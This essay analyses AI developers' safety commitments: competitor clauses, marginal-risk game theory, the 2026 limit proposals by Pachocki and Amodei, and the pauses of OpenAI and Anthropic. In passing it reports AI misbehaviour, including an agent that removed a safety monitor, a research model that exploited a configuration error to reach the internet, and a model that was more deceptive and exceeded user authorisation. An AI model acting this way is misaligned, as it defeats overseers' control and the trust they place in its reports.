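The claim that a company's progress doesn't speed up its rivals is the hardest to defend, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this, at times giving up revenue or a large part of its lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the best practices are still woefully inadequate. Google has released four new Gemini models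 in recent months and regained ground on OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits his description, but it might have released them just as quickly without Anthropic.

A defender of red lines could accept all four claims and still refuse to go ahead. A surgeon shouldn't perform a reckless operation just because a worse surgeon is willing to do it. The usual reply is that the patient is better off with the better surgeon. But a more careful AI developer doesn't replace a less careful one. Both go ahead, and the second model adds its risk to the first's.

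### The competitor clauses

Anthropic has had a competitor clause from the start, and it has widened over time. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The footnote gave the example of a situation in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and in which AI would help to stop it.

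The second version, from October 2024, set much looser conditions. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

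Version 3.4 has three commitments about competitors. The first two, the duties to delay, apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can strongly argue that risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level can strongly argue that risk is contained | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
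| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals adopt demanding safeguards or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic would previously have kept the stricter safeguards by default and now has no duty to delay. It also has no duty to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation the company says it fears.

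When competitors cross the line, Anthropic is likely to rely on marginal risk. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it uses this argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But if Anthropic's progress makes a competitor hurry, some of that competitor's risk was avoidable, and an honest analysis would add it to Anthropic's own.

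OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

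The last condition prevents two companies that both follow the rule from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival can't cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own, because OpenAI's are still better. But a single careless developer with no such rule could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI does not define the word "meaningfully" in that condition.

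### Two developers who each add a little

Marginal-risk reasoning can go wrong even when developers are honest. For example, suppose only two developers, A and B, can build a dangerous model, and each can hold back or proceed. The figures are invented and show the total chance of catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.1% | 1% |
| **A proceeds** | 1% | 1.5% |

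Developers A and B each allow themselves to add up to 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. Neither will proceed first, because that would add 0.9 points. But if B proceeds for any reason, A would add only 0.5 points by following, so A's rule permits it. The total risk is then 1.5%, 15 times what it was when both held back.

B's reason for going ahead could be mistaken. Suppose B hears a false rumour that A has already started. B calculates that it would add 0.5 points and goes ahead, but it actually adds 0.9. A then sees B's model, correctly calculates that following would add 0.5, and goes ahead too, which makes the rumour true. If both developers believed such a rumour at the same time, each would report adding 0.5 points, for a total of 1. The actual increase would be 1.4 points, so neither developer would report the remaining 0.4.

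Usually neither developer will be sure what the other is going to do. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will proceed, A expects its own model to add

0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.4*q* percentage points.

This is within A's limit of 0.6 whenever *q* is at least 75%. If each developer thinks the other is 80% likely to proceed, each expects to add 0.58 points, and both go ahead. At 70%, each expects to add 0.62 points, and both hold back. The models, the dangers and the companies' principles are the same in both cases, but slightly less suspicion reduces the total risk from 1.5% to 0.1%. Economists call this an assurance problem, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

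A developer with an unconditional limit would not follow B across the line, so the total risk would be 1% instead of 1.5%. In this case, at least, one company's restraint would avoid a third of the risk even after a rival had crossed the line.

Going second could still make the world safer if A used its position to make B's model less dangerous. A would have to remove more risk from B's model than A's own model adds, which means more than 0.5 of B's 0.9 points. If A's research and example cut B's contribution by a third, the total would be 1.2%, still worse than if A had stayed out. If they cut it by two-thirds, the total would be 0.9%, and even a developer that gave lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe should proceed. But if A's entry also made B hurry, and this added 0.2 points, A would have to remove more than 0.7. So Amodei has to show that Anthropic's good influence on the industry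 removes more risk than Anthropic adds through its own models and any acceleration it causes.

A conditional limit might keep B from crossing the line in the first place, an advantage these totals leave out. If B knows that A will follow, B can't gain a lasting lead by going first, whereas a rival that never followed would leave the whole market to B. The threat works only if B wants the lead and believes A will hold back otherwise. If it fails, the world ends up at 1.5%.

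OpenAI's conditions would probably stop A from following, because raising the total from 1% to 1.5% looks like a meaningful increase. Anthropic's policy has no numerical allowance, so in a close race the company would have to judge whether adding 0.5 points was justified.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

A limit that every developer observes would remove most of the guesswork. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits of this kind within nine days in November 2026.

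On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

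Lower perplexity means better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start.

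Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens, the small units a model predicts one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their errors per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so the second appears much closer to a limit of 0.70. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem. But Pachocki himself acknowledges that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, and measuring per character would not solve that.

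OpenAI's two principles of 30 November build on his essay. The first is evolving limits on superintelligence, and the second is proof of safeguards at each capability threshold. OpenAI argues that every company should accept the same standards, because otherwise the more cautious companies fall behind. Anthropic gives the same reason for making its own limits conditional.

On the same day Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

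- Companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block any training, internal use or release that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
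- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

Anthropic has started with its own shorter wait of 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

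Google DeepMind's leaders support regulation in general terms, but none of the statements cited here commits Google to stop at any particular point. Demis Hassabis, its chairman, called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). On 1 December he backed the British prime minister's comments on governing AI and called the subject very important (IT之家, 2026, *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*). Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in September that capabilities must not get ahead of safety and that Amodei's plan to slow down was worth considering, though the details needed discussion. Shah and Dragan thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to stay transparent.

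### A fixed limit or a common pace

Amodei's waiting period limits only how quickly a company develops models. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 180 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 270 days, so the company would produce up to a third fewer models a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce output by at most 7%. In the two-developer case, if both companies waited and then proceeded, the total risk would still reach 1.5% unless they had used the time to make their models safer. If that work halved the risk the two models add, the total would be 0.8%, which is much better but still eight times the risk when both hold back.

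Pachocki's limit and Amodei's capability thresholds could require developers to stop for as long as monitoring or safety was inadequate. But they are limits on capability, and each is replaced by a higher one once developers meet its condition. How strict they are depends on numbers and milestones that nobody has proposed yet. The closest thing to the Seoul ceiling is Amodei's suggestion that regulators could block models with unacceptable risks, because this would apply whatever competitors did. It would improve on Seoul in one respect, since someone other than the developer would judge the risk. But Amodei does not rule out a regulator deciding that large benefits make a risk acceptable.

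Some politicians want a fixed limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Outside evaluators may matter more to the assurance problem than any of the thresholds. If A knew that independent evaluators inside B would notice and report a breach, it would have less reason to assume that B was breaching its limits. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access but not the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even under an American law, A would not know what developers in China were doing. Amodei would restrict those developers' access to chips and foreign data centres while seeking a safety agreement with the Chinese government.

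## Whether absolute commitments survive when they become costly

Amodei and Pachocki want developers to promise now that they will stop later if safety has not kept up. AI companies have made similar promises before. Anthropic withdrew one in February 2026, before the promise had ever required the company to stop. OpenAI has stopped work several times since July under its own rules, which it can change.

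### Why a good promise can be a bad one to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains how a government can have good reason to make a promise and later to break it. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But people expect that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees after all. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

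The government in this example is neither greedy nor dishonest, and a developer that cared only about safety could end up in the same position. Suppose it promises to stop at a certain capability, hoping that the prospect of its stopping will push governments and rivals to prepare. If the capability arrives and nobody has prepared, the promise has already failed in that purpose, and stopping might only let someone else take the lead.

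Commercial interests add to the temptation. Suppose a company gains 30 units when it promises to stop above a risk limit, because customers, recruits and regulators trust it more. There is a 20% chance that it will later have to stop, which would cost it 100 units. The promise is worth

30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 units,

so even a company that means to keep its word should make it. But if the model does exceed the limit, the company has already had its 30 units. Stopping costs 100, while breaking the promise costs only the trust it loses, say 40. It breaks the promise. Outsiders who see this coming will not reward the promise in the first place, and the company loses the 10 units it could have gained.

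If breaking the promise cost 120 units instead, the company would keep it and outsiders could rely on it. The company would benefit from having made the promise too expensive to break. Its decision also depends on how long it has to stop. With a penalty of 40 units, the company keeps its word when stopping costs 15, perhaps for a pause of a few weeks, and breaks it when stopping costs 100. A record of short pauses is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to stop for years.

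A developer that changes its mind is not being time-inconsistent if it has learned something that would have led it to make a different promise at the start. The useful test is whether, when it made the promise, it could have foreseen its reason for changing course.

### Values that people call absolute

Individuals also retreat from absolute statements. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things that people say they would not trade for any benefit, such as the survival of a species. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner challenged people who held such values to think of cases in which the benefit might be large enough to justify the trade. People often found some and stopped treating the value as absolute. They were also more willing to accept a violation when the harm was small or unlikely. A developer that promises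 to avoid catastrophe but accepts a 0.1% chance of one makes a similar allowance.

Revising an absolute rule in response to a counterexample can be good reasoning. Someone who says that lying is always wrong, and then thinks of a murderer asking where a victim is hiding, has learned something about their own view. Companies should consider such hard cases before they announce a limit, including cases where a rival has already crossed it.

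*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, examined how people judge others who make such trades. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. They disapproved of an administrator who chose the money, and they thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, participants thought better of one who deliberated for longer. Tetlock called the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

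People accept a taboo trade-off more easily when it is presented as a tragic one. Tetlock found that some opponents of a market in human organs softened when they heard that it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would be protected from exploitation. An AI company that wants to drop a safety limit will therefore get a better hearing if, instead of saying that the limit costs too much, it says that keeping the limit would make the world less safe. The safety argument may be true and sincere, but a company that mainly wanted the revenue would have reason to make it too.

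Participants in these experiments considered hypothetical choices and had no money or power at stake, so the results cannot show how often a company would abandon an absolute commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause.

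For more than two years, Anthropic could meet its requirements without pausing. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on stronger protections. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 revision, believes the policy made the company's models harder to misuse for these weapons. Making them safer in this way involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate.

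The next level would have been far more demanding because Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights against theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be about the same.

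On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. According to Williams and Freund, it also moved protection against state-level theft to its recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached this threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept all the protections already in place.

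The company's main public reason was that a careful developer that stops alone falls behind careless ones. Karnofsky goes further in his defence, writing that a voluntary pause was never a major part of what he hoped these policies would achieve. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks rigid promises can force a company to work on the wrong things, because nobody can predict which safeguards will matter most. He wanted to make the change early because abandoning the promise at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

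He also says that there may be no clear moment to warn of danger. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its stronger protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high, though it could not show that the risk was low. A company that paused amid this uncertainty might persuade nobody.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. The critics had expected Anthropic to revise the details of its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the duty to pause if the safeguards were missing. They argued that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

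Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

Of the two main reasons for the change, competition was easier to foresee than the long grey zone. Anthropic already knew about careless rivals in 2023, when it wrote an exception for an extreme emergency into a footnote. If competition was reason enough to remove the promise later, it was reason enough to make a weaker one then. The grey zone seems more like a real discovery, because the original plan assumed that tests would show more clearly when a model had become dangerous. That discovery justifies redesigning the thresholds, but it less clearly justifies removing the duty to stop, since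 a company that cannot tell whether a risk is high may have more reason for caution.

### The incentive to deny that a model is dangerous

Karnofsky's most damaging evidence against the old promise is the enormous pressure he says it created inside Anthropic to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop on its own. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and disliked it.

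If a company would lose 100 units by honestly declaring a dangerous capability and 200 by getting caught in a false denial, it does better on average to deny the capability whenever the chance of getting caught is below half. When its test results are ambiguous, the company doesn't have to lie, because it can choose the more convenient of two defensible readings. An absolute limit that is expensive to obey therefore puts as much pressure on a developer's judgement of risk as balancing puts on its judgement of benefits.

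Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research. The second was to keep the promise and use the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. The third was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

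Their first reaction was negative, and they still have misgivings. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They argue that Anthropic could have offered firmer substitutes with little difficulty, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve any model above a certain capability, and that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Nine months later, Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block dangerous models.

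### OpenAI's pauses and releases in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI tested that prediction. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before deploying a High-capability model and while developing a Critical-capability one.

The first stops followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume in stages under tighter security. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security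 requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the larger pause on 18 August. The company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It gave the July incident and Astra's possible rating as its reasons, and admitted that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

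The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack bait systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

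This sequence is consistent with the framework, under which a Critical rating leads to stronger safeguards and a model with sufficient safeguards may go ahead. But OpenAI wrote the safeguards, ran most of the tests and decided that 91.5% was enough while it had a finished product waiting. An honest company might have released Astra at that point, but so might one that had given in to pressure. OpenAI's October disclosure about the Astra agent that removed a safety monitor showed that good test results in September had not ruled out such behaviour.

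OpenAI began a second pause in September, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

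Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may have been its most expensive act of restraint. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but announced the decision just before its annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According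 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved in other ways and was less inclined to give up on hard tasks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly on its work, which suggests an absolute limit. But Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", which sounds like balancing. If OpenAI set the bar by making such a trade-off, it could lower the bar for a more valuable model. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needed more time, so the decision may turn out to be a delay.

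By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every customer it had approved for advanced security work, although it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. Within three months, OpenAI had gone from interrupting work on a model because of a Critical rating to having released two models with that rating. Better safeguards could explain the change, but so could a gradual loosening of the standard. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published the level of residual risk it considers acceptable.

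### Anthropic's pauses without a duty to pause

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that neither company was actually stopping.

The company's policy did not require the six-week training delay or the 14-day wait that the company announced in November. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company told TechCrunch that it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents.

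Anthropic's delay supports Karnofsky's argument that a company can show restraint without binding itself in advance. Nine months after dropping its promise, the company chose a longer delay than either of OpenAI's training pauses. But it also chose the date and the length, and announced the delay while asking for a law that would slow its rivals too. Because the delay was voluntary and came at a convenient time, it is a weaker test of restraint than a compulsory delay at a bad time would be.

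### Three explanations of the record

Anthropic's reversal alone might suggest that absolute promises fail when they become expensive. The table compares cases where companies actually stopped with the stop that Anthropic's old promise might have required.

| Stop | Length | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Partly, because Astra might have been Critical |
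| OpenAI's training pause in September | 11 days | Arguably, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development |
| OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date announced | Unclear, because OpenAI cited a standard without a published level |
| Anthropic's training delay in November | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic's pause under its old promise | Possibly years | Yes, unless it used its exception for competitors |

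Companies accepted the stops that lasted weeks, but Anthropic removed the promise that might have stopped it for years. This is consistent with a company keeping its word until stopping would hurt it more than losing trust would. It does not show that the absolute wording caused the failure, because evidence from two companies over one year is too limited to separate the effect of a promise's wording from the effect of how hard it is to keep. No company has kept a balancing promise through a stop of several years either.

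Another explanation is that these promises were never absolute. Anthropic had an exception for reckless competitors and could revise its policy at any time. The Seoul signatories also wrote that their approaches might evolve. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because the exception had always made it conditional and partly because they had doubted Anthropic would pause.

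This explanation conflates being absolute in content with being entrenched. A rule is absolute in content if it has no exception for benefits, and it is entrenched if its author cannot easily change it. A parliament can ban torture without exceptions and repeal the ban the next year. Anthropic's promise had no general exception for benefits, so it was close to absolute in content, but it was barely entrenched. The same is true of the Seoul stop clause. If being able to revise a promise makes it non-absolute, no company can make an absolute promise on its own, and the criticism applies to every voluntary commitment.

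The remaining explanation is that promises fail without outside enforcement, whichever decision rule they contain. In the earlier calculation, the company kept its word only if breaking it would hurt the company more than stopping. Lost trust alone may not do that much harm. Anthropic received a good deal of criticism in February but remained one of the leading developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* argued similarly about OpenAI's August pause, saying that "the norm is fragile and the referee is absent" and that commercial pressure would be the real test.

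Existing laws provide only a partial outside check on these commitments. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them write the framework and change it if they publish their reasons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing that document. Under the European Union's code of practice, a company agrees to go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to the Seoul clause, although the company still makes the first judgement.

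Lack of enforcement best explains why Anthropic dropped its promise, why it could do so easily, and why OpenAI's decision to release Astra is hard to check. But no developer has yet faced a long and costly stop that an outside body could enforce, so the case for enforcement depends more on Kydland and Prescott's reasoning than on experience in AI. A government can also face time inconsistency if it comes to depend on a frontier company for tax revenue or military advantage.

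### Whether balancing holds up any better

A balancing rule largely avoids time inconsistency, because the developer promises only to do what looks best when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott called this discretion and argued that it can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even when the people exercising it are competent and well-meaning. Rivals and others cannot plan around discretion, because a promise to weigh benefits and risks later gives them little information about whether Anthropic will stop at a certain risk.

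A balancing commitment is also easier to weaken unnoticed than an absolute limit. In the earlier example of biased estimates, a developer could justify a harmful general release by raising its benefit estimate by a quarter and lowering its risk estimate by a fifth. Outsiders would struggle to prove that either change was unreasonable. Under the 0.1% ceiling, the developer would have to cut its risk estimate by two-thirds or publicly change the ceiling.

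When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, people noticed and the company had to defend itself. If its policy had instead weighed risks against benefits since 2023, the company could have steadily accepted more risk without changing the policy's wording. A balancing rule may therefore remain unchanged for longer than an absolute limit, while restraining the company less.

Balancing does make candour easier, because a developer that doesn't have to stop when it reports a high risk has less reason to deny the risk. Karnofsky expected Anthropic's reports to become more honest once the penalty for bad news was gone. One piece of evidence for this is Anthropic's conclusion in November 2026 that it had met its test of dramatically accelerating AI progress. Williams and Freund note that the company had previously used the same test to define its highest threshold for automated research. Under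 the old policy, the same conclusion would probably have required Anthropic to pause or to protect against state-backed thieves, whereas the new policy allowed it to announce the conclusion and continue.

But the announcement appeared in an amended prospectus, where misleading investors can have serious legal consequences. The threat of those consequences may therefore have encouraged honesty as much as the softer policy did. The announcement also shows a drawback of that policy, since the public learned about the acceleration but got no guarantee that anyone would act on it.

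A regulator could try to get both by separating the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold from the decision about whether work can continue. Independent evaluators with access to the company's data would make the first decision, so the company's wish to avoid a pause would have less influence on the finding. The regulator would make the second, which would prevent the company from rewriting the rule on the day it applied. The pressure would then fall on the evaluators and the regulator, whose funding and appointments would need to be outside the company's control.
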